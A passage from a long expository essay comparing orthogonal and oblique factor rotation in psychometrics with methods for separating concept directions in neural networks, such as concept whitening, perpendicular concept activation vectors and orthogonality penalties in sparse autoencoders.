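The oblique factors correlate between 0.21 and 0.28, and their loadings match how Thurstone constructed the variables. In the orthogonal solution, the variable height times length loads 0.18 on width, although its formula does not contain width. Such loadings reflect the fact that tall and long boxes also tend to be wide.

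The box data are good evidence that an oblique rotation can recover correlated dimensions, but weaker evidence against orthogonal rotation, which also found the three dimensions with only small errors. The dimensions correlate weakly (about 0.25 for height and length, according to both solutions), so forcing the factors to be uncorrelated caused little error. Allowing the factors to correlate is not enough to recover the dimensions, since direct quartimin allows it and fails. Geomin reached the good solution from only 16 of 100 random starts.

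### Second-order factors

Before rotation, all four tests in the example loaded 0.80 on the first factor, which looks like Spearman's g. Varimax replaced it with a verbal factor and a numerical factor, neither of which is general. The variance that all four tests share is now divided between the two columns, and the table doesn't show that it is shared.

With an oblique rotation, the general ability turns up again in the factor correlation matrix Φ. An analyst can treat the factors as if they were tests and ask whether a single further factor explains their correlations. Thurstone called this a second-order factor. If ρₖ is the correlation of factor k with the second-order factor g, then any two factors j and k should correlate

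φⱼₖ = ρⱼρₖ

Thurstone demonstrated this on 32 trapezoids. Four lengths determine the shape of each figure, and he chose them so that a figure with one large dimension tended to have others. He took sixteen measurements of each figure and rotated obliquely, which gave four factors corresponding to the four lengths. The six correlations among these factors ranged from 0.32 to 0.53. A single second-order factor, which correlated 0.71, 0.70, 0.73 and 0.45 with the four, reproduced all six to within 0.02. He used four factors rather than three because one second-order factor can nearly always account for the three correlations among three factors. With four factors, the model had to fit six correlations with only four numbers, so it could have failed.

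Thurstone interpreted the second-order factor as size, but warned that it was a product of how he had drawn the figures. If he had picked the four lengths at random, the factors would have been nearly uncorrelated. He also described how to create a size factor on purpose, by starting with 32 trapezoids with unrelated dimensions and adding two copies of each, one with twice the area and one with three times the area. The same four factors then correlate. A second-order factor can therefore reflect how the sample was put together, so Thurstone wanted to see the same pattern in several differently selected groups before anyone looked for a cause.

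For intelligence, second-order factors offered a compromise. Ferrando (2021), in *Seven Decades of Factor Analysis*, describes the 1940s as a contest between Thurstone's group in Chicago, which used correlated factors, and a London group, which used hierarchical models derived from Spearman's theory. Thurstone suggested that both could be right. On this view, people have several distinguishable abilities, and a general factor influences test performance through them. Two tests with no ability in common would then correlate only because of the general factor.

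### Turning correlated factors into uncorrelated ones

Anyone who accepts a second-order factor but wants uncorrelated axes can have both, at the price of an extra factor. Psychologists call the conversion the Schmid-Leiman transformation, after a paper of 1957, although Thurstone had already worked it out for a single second-order factor. It splits each correlated factor into a part that g explains and a remainder:

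fₖ = ρₖg + √(1 − ρₖ²) sₖ

Here sₖ is a group factor with variance 1, uncorrelated with g and with the other group factors. Substituting this equation into the factor model splits all loadings on factor k in the same proportions. A test that loads λ on factor k loads λρₖ on g and λ√(1 − ρₖ²) on sₖ.

In the four-test example the two factors correlate 0.75. If both depend equally on g, each correlates √0.75 = 0.87 with it.

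| | Correlated factors (verbal, numerical) | After the transformation (general, verbal group, numerical group) |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and reading | 0.85, 0 | 0.74, 0.42, 0 |
| Arithmetic and number series | 0, 0.85 | 0.74, 0, 0.42 |

Both descriptions imply the same correlations between the tests. The second makes it easier to see how much of a test's variance reflects general ability, because its squared loadings add up without a joint term.

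But the verbal group factor is what remains of verbal ability after removing everything it shares with g, and it correlates only √(1 − 0.75) = 0.50 with verbal ability. A reader who takes the column headed "verbal" to mean verbal ability will be badly misled. Symmetric whitening of the verbal and numerical factors would give two axes, each correlating 0.91 with the factor it represents.

The transformation also produces three factors from two. A person's exact verbal and numerical abilities are not enough to work out the three new values, because two equations do not determine three unknowns. In Thurstone's geometrical terms, the new axes require a dimension that the tests do not span.

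Finally, the transformation gives all tests of the same ability the same ratio of general to group loading. In the example, that ratio is 0.87 to 0.50 for both vocabulary and reading. If reading draws more heavily on general ability than vocabulary does, the transformed table cannot show it.

### How promax and oblimin work

Promax starts from an orthogonal solution and exaggerates it. It has four steps:

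1. Rotate the factors with varimax.
2. Raise each loading to a power, usually the fourth, and keep its sign. This shrinks small loadings much more than large ones. The result is the target.
3. Find the oblique transformation that brings the varimax loadings as close as possible to the target, by least squares.
4. Rescale the factors to variance 1 and calculate their correlations.

In the four-test example, the smaller varimax loading is 45 per cent of the larger one. Raising both to the fourth power reduces the ratio to 4 per cent. The final loadings depend on the power as follows.

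| Power | Loading on own factor | Loading on other factor | Factor correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as varimax) | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

Higher powers push the smaller loading towards zero and the factor correlation towards 0.75. All of these solutions fit the data equally well.

Direct oblimin has no intermediate target. It searches over all oblique rotations for the one that minimises

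Σⱼ<ₖ [ Σᵢ λᵢⱼ²λᵢₖ² − (γ/n)(Σᵢ λᵢⱼ²)(Σᵢ λᵢₖ²) ]

where n is the number of tests. The first term is large when tests have sizeable loadings on both factors of a pair, and zero when no test loads on more than one factor. With γ = 0 only this term remains, and the method is direct quartimin. In the four-test example, the oblique solution brings it to zero. The factors do not collapse into each other, because two nearly identical factors would need enormous loadings to reproduce the differences between the tests, and enormous loadings raise the criterion.

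The second term controls how strongly the factors correlate. According to *Temporal Functional Factor Analysis of Brain Connectivity* (2025), the factors are most correlated at γ = 0 and become less correlated as γ becomes more negative. Positive values can produce degenerate solutions, so analysts generally avoid them.

### Can an oblique rotation reveal uncorrelated factors?

The usual reference for the modern argument is a 1999 review of factor analysis in psychology by Leandre Fabrigar and colleagues. An oblique rotation allows factors to correlate but does not force them to. It can return a correlation of zero if the factors are uncorrelated, whereas an orthogonal rotation always returns zero. *Development and Validation of a Scale for Measuring Instructors' Attitudes* (2010) used the oblique rotation promax for this reason, and cites Fabrigar and colleagues for the expectation that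 psychological constructs will correlate. Osborne (2015), in *What is Rotating in Exploratory Factor Analysis?*, concludes that oblique rotation has little downside even when the factors turn out to be unrelated.

Osborne's example is a survey that asked engineering students eight questions about how well their course had prepared them to solve problems and six about their interest in engineering. Osborne chose these two scales because they should have been minimally correlated. Oblimin gave a factor correlation of 0.37, and none of the 14 questions had a loading above 0.08 in absolute value on the wrong factor. After varimax, 13 of the 14 had loadings between 0.14 and 0.22 on the wrong factor. Osborne acknowledges that both solutions lead to the same two scales, but only oblimin shows that preparation and interest are correlated.

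The mistake can be worse when the method also pushes small loadings to zero. Hirose and Yamamoto (2013), in *Estimation of oblique structure via penalized likelihood factor analysis*, simulated 50 observations of six variables. The first three loaded 0.9 on one factor, the other three loaded 0.9 on a second, and the factors had a correlation of 0.6. To push small loadings to zero, they estimated the loadings with a penalty on the sum of their absolute values. This table gives the loadings on the first factor.

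| | Variables 1 to 3 | Variables 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| True loadings | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Estimated with uncorrelated factors | 0.87, 0.83, 0.89 | 0.59, 0.53, 0.54 |
| Estimated with correlated factors | 0.85, 0.78, 0.89 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.02 |

With uncorrelated factors, the first factor wrongly looks like a general factor behind all six variables. The model has to express the two true factors as mixtures of two uncorrelated ones. A symmetric mixture gives each true factor weights of 0.95 and 0.32, which add up to 2.53 across both factors. Keeping the first factor as it is and writing the second as 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of a new, uncorrelated factor gives a total of only 1 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.4, so the penalty is smaller for this lopsided solution. Variables 4 to 6 then load 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 on the first factor.

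However, an oblique rotation recovers uncorrelated factors only if those factors also give the simplest loadings, so the argument that it handles both cases is too strong. Suppose that vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and number series depended on two uncorrelated abilities, with the varimax loadings of 0.78 and 0.35. Direct quartimin would still give a correlation of 0.75, because the correlated solution has simpler loadings and fits exactly as well.

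Varimax assumes that the abilities are uncorrelated, and the usual oblique criteria assume that enough of the tests are pure. Researchers can help meet the second assumption by choosing tests carefully. Ferrando describes how Thurstone's group formed hypotheses about the factors in advance and chose several tests for each, as pure as they could make them. But choosing different tests won't make two abilities uncorrelated among the people who take them. For research on abilities, this difference seems a better reason to prefer oblique rotation than the claim that it can do no harm.

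### The 24 mental tests

The battery of 24 mental tests from the previous section is the standard real example. Karl Holzinger and Frances Swineford published the data in 1939, and researchers usually extract four factors, interpreted as spatial ability, verbal ability, speed and memory. Browne applied infomax rotation, which favors loading tables in which the test is highly informative about the factor, to the scores of 145 of the participants. After oblique rotation, the correlations between factors ranged from 0.41 to 0.52. One verbal test loaded 0.75 on the verbal factor and 0.20, 0.20 and 0.11 on the others after orthogonal rotation. It loaded 0.77 on the verbal factor and 0.00, 0.12 and −0.04 on the others after oblique rotation.

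Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, reanalysed the data of all 301 participants and gave each rotation a score for interpretability. The score is the geometric mean of two quantities:

I = √(explained variance × sparseness)

The explained variance is the share of the tests' total variance that the four factors account for, here 0.460. Sparseness measures how far each factor concentrates its loadings on a few tests. For a factor with loadings λ₁ to λₙ it is

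(n^(1/4) − ‖λ‖₂/‖λ‖₄) / (n^(1/4) − 1)

where ‖λ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared loadings and ‖λ‖₄ is the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers. It equals 0 when all the loadings are the same size and 1 when only one of them differs from zero. The overall sparseness is an average over the factors, weighted by how much variance each explains. Since correlated factors have no separate shares of variance, the method whitens them symmetrically to calculate the weights.

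The table's last column gives the typical size (root mean square) of the factor correlations, calculated from the orthogonality score that Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues report.

| Rotation | Index I | Sparseness | Typical factor correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.326 | 0.231 | 0 |
| Varimax | 0.440 | 0.422 | 0 |
| Oblimin | 0.483 | 0.507 | 0.31 |
| Geomin | 0.484 | 0.510 | 0.35 |
| Infomax | 0.489 | 0.520 | 0.44 |
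| Promax | 0.488 | 0.519 | 0.48 |

The other orthogonal rotations scored between 0.437 and 0.440, so every oblique rotation outscored every orthogonal one. Rotation does not change the explained variance, so the whole difference comes from sparseness, which is 20 to 23 per cent higher for the oblique rotations than for varimax.

This result confirms that correlated factors give a tidier table for these tests, but it was nearly guaranteed. An oblique rotation has more freedom to make loadings small, and the index does not penalize the six factor correlations that the reader must then consider. The size of the gap is more informative, because it varies between data sets. On Boston housing data, promax scored 0.601 and varimax 0.511. On 26 personality items answered by 2,794 people, promax scored 0.496 and varimax 0.477, and oblique geomin did no better than varimax. Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues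 attribute this to the Big Five being nearly independent. Correlated factors seem to help a lot with abilities but rather little with personality.

### How far do the factors correlate?

In the same table, the typical factor correlation is 0.31 with oblimin and 0.48 with promax, although both are oblique rotations applied to the same people and tests, with the same fit. These factor correlations don't follow the common advice, which Osborne repeats, that oblique methods tend to give similar results and that software defaults are generally fine, though the advice may hold for the loadings.

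Any analysis that uses these correlations also depends on the rotation criterion. If all four factors correlated equally, a second-order factor would explain 31 per cent of the variance of each ability under oblimin and 48 per cent under promax, so the estimated importance of general intelligence would depend heavily on which one the researcher chose. Researchers who report Φ should name the criterion they used and preferably show the result under another.

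A separate problem arises when analysts set loadings to exactly zero. Confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a structure specified in advance, often allows each variable only one factor. Suppose that two factors really correlate 0.3, and that every test loads 0.7 on its own factor and 0.1 on the other. Two tests of the same factor then have a covariance of

0.7² + 0.1² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.542

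and two tests of different factors have a covariance of

2 × 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × (0.7² + 0.1²) = 0.290

A model without the small loadings can attribute the second figure only to the factor correlation, which it estimates as 0.290/0.542 = 0.54. Omitting loadings of 0.1, which most analysts would ignore, nearly doubles the estimated correlation. In this example the restricted model also fits perfectly, so a test of fit would not reveal the error.

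*Robust oblique Target-rotation for small samples* (2023) cites empirical work that found such overestimates of factor correlations, and recommends target rotation to avoid them. In target rotation, the analyst specifies which loadings should be zero, and the method brings them as close to zero as it can without changing the fit, so small loadings needed to fit the data can remain. In simulations with small samples, however, the factor correlations came out somewhat too low even with the paper's improved version of target rotation.

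### Ertel's case against simple structure

Some critics reject simple structure, the aim that varimax and oblimin share. Ertel's *Factor Analysis* (2013) argues that it was a mistake from the beginning. Most things that scientists measure have several causes, so a method that tries to give each variable as few factors as possible is likely to misdescribe them. Ertel quotes the textbook author Harry Harman, who admitted that a solution with one uncorrelated factor per variable is "practically impossible with empirical data" but still recommended aiming for it.

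One of Ertel's examples, taken from another textbook, uses blood pressure readings from ninety men. Each man has six systolic and six diastolic readings, all from the same half-hour, which makes twelve variables. Rotation to simple structure produces a systolic factor and a diastolic factor. Ertel objects that these are not two separate causes, because blood pressure is one quantity measured at two moments of the heartbeat. The unrotated solution represents this better, with a general factor for blood pressure and a smaller factor for the difference between the two readings.

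Ertel does not think oblique rotation solves the problem. Oblique rotation first breaks up the general factor and then needs second-order factors and the Schmid-Leiman transformation to put it back together, which Ertel calls cumbersome. The book's alternative is a rotation called varimin, which aims for complex loadings instead of simple ones. To interpret a varimin factor, the analyst looks for two variables with similar loadings on every other factor and very different loadings on this one, and asks what distinguishes them.

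Ertel is right that a simple table is not evidence of simple causes, but a complex table is not evidence of complex causes either, because varimin chooses among the same equally good solutions as every other rotation. His criticism also applies more to the later criteria than to Thurstone's rules, which allow most variables to have several causes, as 23 of the 26 measurements in the box problem do. Thurstone wrote that positions of the axes have validity "only in so far as they are suggestive of fruitful scientific interpretation". Ertel's general factor for blood pressure meets that standard, but the reason is what physiologists know about circulation. Treatment, for example, aims to improve blood pressure as a whole.

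## The case for separating concept axes in neural networks

The main reason for separating concept axes is that interpretability researchers want to change what a network does, one concept at a time, as well as describe it. If an image classifier has learned to rely on a timestamp in the corner of a photograph, an engineer would like to remove the timestamp's influence and leave everything else alone. An axis that mixes the timestamp with whatever tends to appear beside it is poorly suited to this. The dispute over rotation in psychology involved little of this concern, because psychologists use factors mainly to describe people and could not raise a person's verbal ability to see what else changed.

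### Concept whitening

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) builds the separation into the network. Its module replaces a batch normalisation layer, which standardises each coordinate of the activations but leaves the coordinates correlated. Concept whitening also removes the correlations, then rotates the result so that chosen axes line up with named concepts. The method makes the scores on any two axes uncorrelated over the training images. The axes are also perpendicular, but only in the whitened space.

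The rotation uses the freedom that whitening leaves. For each concept j, the researcher supplies nⱼ example images. Let ψ(z) be the whitened activations of an image and qⱼ the axis reserved for concept j. The module looks for the axes that maximise

Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σ qⱼᵀψ(z), subject to QᵀQ = I

where the inner sum runs over the examples of concept j and the columns of Q are the axes. Each term is the average score of a concept's examples on that concept's own axis. The constraint keeps the axes at right angles, so the rotation does not undo the whitening. Training alternates between the network's ordinary task and this objective, with one update of the rotation every 20 batches.

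Chen and colleagues tested the module on networks that recognise scenes such as bedrooms and airfields. The concepts were everyday objects cropped from a separate photo collection. The researchers took trained networks, replaced one layer with the module and trained for one more pass through the data. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in all four architectures. The largest loss was from 54.5 to 53.9 per cent, and two networks improved slightly.

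To measure separation, Chen and colleagues took images of seven concepts and calculated the average cosine between the activations of images showing different concepts. It was 0.74 in the standard network and 0.05 with concept whitening. That drop overstates the improvement, because whitening also made images of the same concept less alike. Chen and colleagues also report the ratio of the similarity between different concepts to the similarity within a concept, which fell from 0.94 to 0.35. These figures imply that the average cosine between two images of the same concept fell from roughly 0.8 to roughly 0.14. The ratio accounts for this change, so it is the fairer measure, and it still shows a clear gain.

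A standard network with extra training to classify the seven concepts separated their representations barely more than one without it, with a cosine of about 0.74 and a ratio of 0.85. A network can therefore classify concepts well without making their representations perpendicular.

A single image can score high on several uncorrelated axes, as a photograph of a person in bed did on the "person" and "bed" axes. Concepts that nearly always appear together are harder to separate. When Chen and colleagues placed the module in the second layer, the images with the highest scores for "airplane" showed white or grey objects on a blue background. In deeper layers, a photograph of a sunset moved up the airplane axis, which they suggest may be because the network uses sky to detect airplanes.

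They acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict for this reason, because some concepts, such as "airplane" and "sky", really are correlated. The axis for one such concept has to subtract some of the other, as in the earlier whitening arithmetic. They propose grouping the concepts into general topics, so that axes within a topic could correlate freely while axes from different topics would stay uncorrelated. The covariance matrix would then be block-diagonal instead of the identity, with nonzero entries only inside the blocks.

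Chen and colleagues left this idea for future work. It would let concept axes correlate within a topic but keep them uncorrelated between topics, so someone would still have to find topics that are uncorrelated. Even scores for seemingly unrelated concepts like beds and airplanes would probably correlate negatively, because indoor and outdoor objects rarely appear in the same photograph.

### Perpendicular concept activation vectors

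Concept whitening requires retraining the network. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) instead leave the network unchanged and adjust the concept directions, which vision researchers call concept activation vectors. They start with the vector that best predicts the activations from a concept's labels. When the labels only record whether the concept is present, this vector points from the average activation without the concept toward the average activation with it, which is also how steering vectors are commonly computed.

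Such vectors pick up correlations in the data. Suppose that beards and neckties have perpendicular directions inside a network, each of length 1, and that each appears in half of the photographs, with a correlation of 0.5. Neckties are then more common in photographs with beards than in those without, so the difference in averages for "beard" is one unit of the beard direction plus half a unit of the necktie direction, or (1, 0.5). For "necktie" it is (0.5, 1). The cosine between these vectors is 0.8, although the true directions are perpendicular. Steering with the beard vector would therefore also add half a unit of the necktie direction.

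Erogullari and colleagues add a penalty for such overlaps:

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV measures how well each vector fits its own concept. The rows of C are the concept vectors, scaled to length 1, so CCᵀ contains their pairwise cosines. The penalty is the sum of squared differences between CCᵀ and the identity matrix, and α sets the penalty's weight. The method constrains the vectors' directions but not the scores.

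In the beard example, the perpendicular pair closest to (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the true directions. The penalty can therefore undo an overlap that came from the data, but it would be just as strong if the network's own directions overlapped. For example, the directions of the earlier cat and happiness features have a cosine of 0.6, and their probes read them without interference. If the features are uncorrelated in the data, the differences in averages already point the right way. Making these directions perpendicular turns each by about 18 degrees, and adding one unit of cat then removes a third of a unit of happiness, as measured by those probes.

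An analyst could also use multiple regression to predict the activations from both labels at once. If the concepts' effects are additive, this recovers the true directions whether or not they are perpendicular. The case for the penalty therefore depends on believing that the concepts have perpendicular directions inside the network, and correlated labels alone don't justify that belief.

#### Tests on faces and birds

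Erogullari and colleagues tested the penalty on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, and on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images. They created a correlation in the bird images by pairing each type of beak with a particular type of tail 70 per cent of the time. They used two networks for each collection. Within 300 rounds of training, the concept vectors were perpendicular or very nearly so, and they still separated images with and without each concept almost as well as before.

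Individual concepts differed from that average. On CelebA, the vector for "pale skin" became better at recognising its concept, the vector for "black hair" stayed about the same and the vector for "young" worsened the most. Some of the overlapping concepts are also hard to imagine separately. The original vectors for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" were very similar, and smiling raises the cheeks. A perpendicular "smiling" vector may represent something other than what people mean by the word.

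Erogullari and colleagues tried penalty weights α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ on one of the networks. Values between about 10⁻⁴ and 1 made the vectors perpendicular without loss of accuracy, and small penalties even improved accuracy slightly. With much larger values, accuracy collapsed. The penalty depends only on the cosines between concept vectors, so it is zero for any perpendicular set, whatever the vectors represent. Only L_CAV ties a vector to its concept, and when the penalty outweighs it, the method returns arbitrary perpendicular directions. Varimax avoids this because it also rewards readable loadings.

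The most useful evidence comes from steering. When Erogullari and colleagues added the original "necktie" vector to an image generator's internal representation, the altered faces gained neckties but also moustaches and eyeglasses. The perpendicular vector added the necktie and changed other features much less. Erogullari and colleagues showed this with example pictures and did not count how often it worked.

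A second experiment did measure accuracy. Forty per cent of the photographs of blond people carried a timestamp, compared with 0.5 per cent of the others, so that a network would learn to use the timestamp as a shortcut. Half of the photographs with a timestamp and a tenth of those without also had a white box pasted into them. Removing the original timestamp vector from the activations reduced the network's reliance on the shortcut a little, but accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped sharply. When the perpendicular vector was removed instead, the network performed well both on ordinary photographs and on photographs that all carried a timestamp.

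This experiment suits the method well. The box and the timestamp look nothing alike and appear together only because the experimenters arranged it, so the overlap between their vectors probably came from the data, as in the beard example. The result is good evidence that the penalty can remove an accidental association, but weaker evidence about how it handles concepts like smiling and high cheekbones, whose connection is not an accident of the photographs.

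### Absorption in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which are trained without labels, have the same problem. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) addresses absorption, in which a feature for a general concept fails to activate on some instances of it because a more specific feature activates instead. In the paper's example, a feature for words that start with E activates on every such word except "elephant".

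Absorption occurs because concepts are correlated and training rewards sparsity. The word "elephant" always starts with E, so an accurate description of it would use two active features, one for the initial letter and one for the animal. The autoencoder can use just one by giving the elephant feature a direction that combines both and leaving the E feature inactive. If the original directions were perpendicular and equally long, the combined direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction for E. Anyone using the E feature to find words that start with E would then miss "elephant".

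Korznikov and colleagues therefore penalise high cosines between feature directions. At each training step, they divide the features at random into groups. For each feature, they find the largest cosine with any other feature in its group, square it, and add the average of these squares to the training objective. Comparing features only within groups keeps the computation manageable. Like the penalty on concept activation vectors, this one constrains directions, not scores. It cannot make every pair of directions exactly perpendicular, because the autoencoder has 65,536 features and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, the language model they studied, have only 2,304 dimensions.

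Korznikov and colleagues report 65 per cent less absorption than in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, with an average of 70 active features per word. They also report 15 per cent less composition, the merging of independent concepts such as "red" and "square" into one feature. The reduction in absorption is the stronger evidence, because a penalty on cosines would lower their measure of composition almost automatically. They measured composition by how well a smaller dictionary could rebuild the feature directions, and less similar directions are harder to rebuild this way.

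They also report 9 per cent more distinct features, counting a feature as unique if its cosine with every feature of the other autoencoder is below 0.2. Nine per cent of their features met this standard, against 1.5 per cent of the ordinary autoencoder's. An unmatched direction could represent a concept the other autoencoder missed, but the count alone doesn't establish that it represents any concept.

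Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison in a later layer of Gemma 2 2B and in Llama 3 8B, another language model. The table includes a Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size so that the smaller ones must represent general concepts. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

| Model | Autoencoder | Average cosine with nearest feature | Absorption rate | Explained variance |
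|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary (BatchTopK) | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.811 |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary (BatchTopK) | 0.327 | 0.148 | 0.769 |
| Llama 3 8B | OrtSAE | 0.107 | 0.070 | 0.762 |
| Llama 3 8B | Matryoshka | 0.149 | 0.022 | 0.722 |

The penalty more than halved absorption in both models and barely reduced reconstruction accuracy. The Matryoshka autoencoder had much less absorption still, even though its features were further from perpendicular. Overlapping directions therefore seem to be more a symptom of absorption than its cause. A method that protects general concepts directly can reduce absorption more than one that only pushes directions apart, though Korznikov and colleagues object that the Matryoshka design needs about 50 per cent more computation and can merge correlated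 features.

Results were mixed on tests of practical use. OrtSAE was about 6 per cent better at removing an unwanted association, such as using gender to guess someone's profession, though the Matryoshka autoencoder again did best. All the autoencoders performed about equally well at finding a single concept in a few features and at changing one fact about a city without changing others.

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reserve some features of a sparse autoencoder for named relations, such as a person's birth city, and leave the rest free. Despite its name, their orthogonality penalty applies to correlations between the scores of the reserved features and those of the free ones, rather than to directions. It is meant to stop information about a relation from leaking into the free features. The penalty doesn't cover correlations among the named relations themselves, which is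 sensible because, as Yang and colleagues point out, someone's employer and city of work are correlated.

### A bound on interference

The methods so far assume that perpendicular directions make interventions cleaner. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, try to prove it. They write the activations as a sum of feature directions f₁ to f_d, each of length 1, weighted by feature values. The model then reads each feature by projecting the activations onto that feature's direction. If an experimenter adds δ to feature j, the reading of any other feature k changes by

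δ × fₖᵀfⱼ

which is zero when the two directions are perpendicular. Miller and colleagues compare the model's output probabilities after the intervention with those of an ideal model in which only feature j changes. If K features are active at a time and their values are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance σ², the average squared difference is at most

½‖A‖²(d − 1)μ(Kσ² + δ²)

Here μ is the average squared inner product between different features, and ‖A‖ measures how strongly feature values can affect the output. The σ² term is the error before any intervention, and the δ² term is the error the intervention adds. Only the σ² term relies on feature values being uncorrelated.

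The bound depends on the model reading features by projection, so it would not describe a model that used something like the cat and happiness probes. For a model that does read by projection, the bound is a good reason to want small inner products.

The Welch bound, a classical result that Miller and colleagues cite, implies that (d − 1)μ cannot fall below d/m − 1, where d is the number of features and m is the number of dimensions. With the 65,536 features and 2,304 dimensions of their main experiment, the minimum is about 27.4, and random directions would average about 28.4. Random directions are therefore close to the best possible by this measure, which confirms that low interference is not evidence that the directions represent the right concepts.

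#### Swapping names

Miller and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with different penalties on the squared inner products between features. They inserted each one halfway through Gemma 2 2B, so that all information had to pass through it, and then trained the rest of the model to work with it on mathematical word problems. This goes further than choosing axes for an existing network, because the model could adapt to the nearly perpendicular features. Its accuracy on the problems did not fall.

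They then found 12 features that each represented a male first name. In 30 word problems, they replaced each name's feature with each of the others, for a total of 3,960 tests. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent without a penalty. In a less formal test, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for aquariums. The model wrote about Aquaman instead, and still calculated correctly that he would write 624 pages of letters in a year.

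A clean intervention should also leave the rest of the answer unchanged. Miller and colleagues measured how much of the original wording remained and how much the mix of active features changed.

| Penalty | Share of original wording kept | Shift in active features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty did best on both measures, but only by a small margin, and the two intermediate penalties did worse than no penalty. If smaller inner products reliably reduced side effects, both measures should have improved with each increase in the penalty, as the success rate for names did. Miller and colleagues accept that the intermediate results are inconclusive.

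The correct arithmetic is also weak evidence of isolation because, as the paper acknowledges, the answer is the same whether Mike or Aquaman writes the letters. Names are also alternatives to one another rather than concepts that tend to occur together, so the test does not show whether the penalty would help someone change, for example, formality without changing medical content.

### Concepts that can vary separately

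All these methods need a reason to make a particular pair of concepts perpendicular. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, offer one that doesn't require the concepts to be uncorrelated. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change freely while the other stays fixed. A word's language and gender are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Changing a word from English to French and changing it from English to Russian are not separable, since both changes can't be made at once.

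Separable concepts can be correlated. If French texts were mostly about men, language would predict gender, and a probe trained on those texts could learn to use one as a sign of the other. Park and colleagues avoid this by defining a concept's direction using pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". The difference between those two word vectors does not depend on what proportion of French texts are about men.

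They then look for a way of measuring angles that makes separable concepts perpendicular, which they call a causal inner product. As explained earlier, a language model's output probabilities leave the choice of inner product open. To settle it, they assume that if someone draws a word at random from the model's vocabulary, its scores on two separable concepts are uncorrelated. The inner product they use is

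⟨v, w⟩ = vᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ w

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This is the ordinary inner product after whitening the vocabulary. The method therefore constrains directions, but finds the right angles by assuming uncorrelated scores over a particular population, in which every word counts once. In actual text, common words count more often. A small hypothetical example shows the difference.

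| | Count in vocabulary | Count in a sample of text |
|---|---|---|
| King | 1 | 25 |
| Queen | 1 | 25 |
| Roi | 1 | 40 |
| Reine | 1 | 10 |
| Correlation between "French" and "female" | 0 | −0.31 |

The concepts are perpendicular under the causal inner product in either case, because that inner product does not depend on the text. Using it is better justified than decorrelating scores over whatever text is available, but it is still a choice of population, as fixing Φ at the identity was in factor analysis.

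Park and colleagues also prove that steering a model along one concept does not change the odds for a separable concept. Let λ be the vector that changes the language when added to the model's final representation of a text, and let γ be the direction from male to female words. If the two concepts are separable, λᵀγ = 0, so adding λ makes French words more likely without changing the odds of "queen" against "king". As in the cat and happiness example, this does not require the steering vectors for the two concepts to be perpendicular, although the penalties in the previous methods try to make them so.

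#### How much do the right angles show?

The theory is more convincing than the measurements that accompany it. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats the tests of a follow-up paper, which used the same whitening to study categories such as "animal" and "mammal", and adds cases where nobody would expect a meaningful result. The tests gave nearly perpendicular directions for joy and sadness, for made-up categories of unrelated objects, and for concepts in a model whose word vectors were untrained random numbers. Random directions are already nearly perpendicular in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the size used in the tested model, where the cosine between them is typically about 0.02.

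Joy and sadness are a debatable counterexample, because a text can express both and they may well be separable by Park and colleagues' definition. That objection doesn't apply to the random categories or the untrained model. These two cases support the warning about right angles in whitened spaces that Lee and colleagues cite, but they don't refute the idea that separable concepts should be perpendicular.

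*When Language Representations Interact* applies the causal inner product to all 28 pairs of eight European languages in three language models. Most contrasts with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, which could be an effect of whitening. The remaining overlaps may be more informative, because they followed known similarities between languages, a pattern that random directions would not produce. Adding the language directions to a model's representations shifted the odds of individual words but gave only limited control over the text it then generated.

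The method also covers only some concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) points out that it needs pairs of single words or word fragments that differ only in the concept. Even "king" and "queen" are ambiguous, since they are also neighbouring playing cards. Truthfulness has no such pairs, because no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Researchers who want a truthfulness direction have to compare whole statements instead, and the direction can then reflect any other difference between the true and false statements they collected.

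## The case for letting concept axes stay related in neural networks

Trained networks often place related concepts close together. In language models, researchers have found clusters of features with similar meanings, and the months of the year arranged in a circle. If such arrangements help a network perform its task, the angles between concept directions are informative, and a method that treats overlap as a defect and forces the directions to right angles discards that information.

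### Words that help rebuild one another

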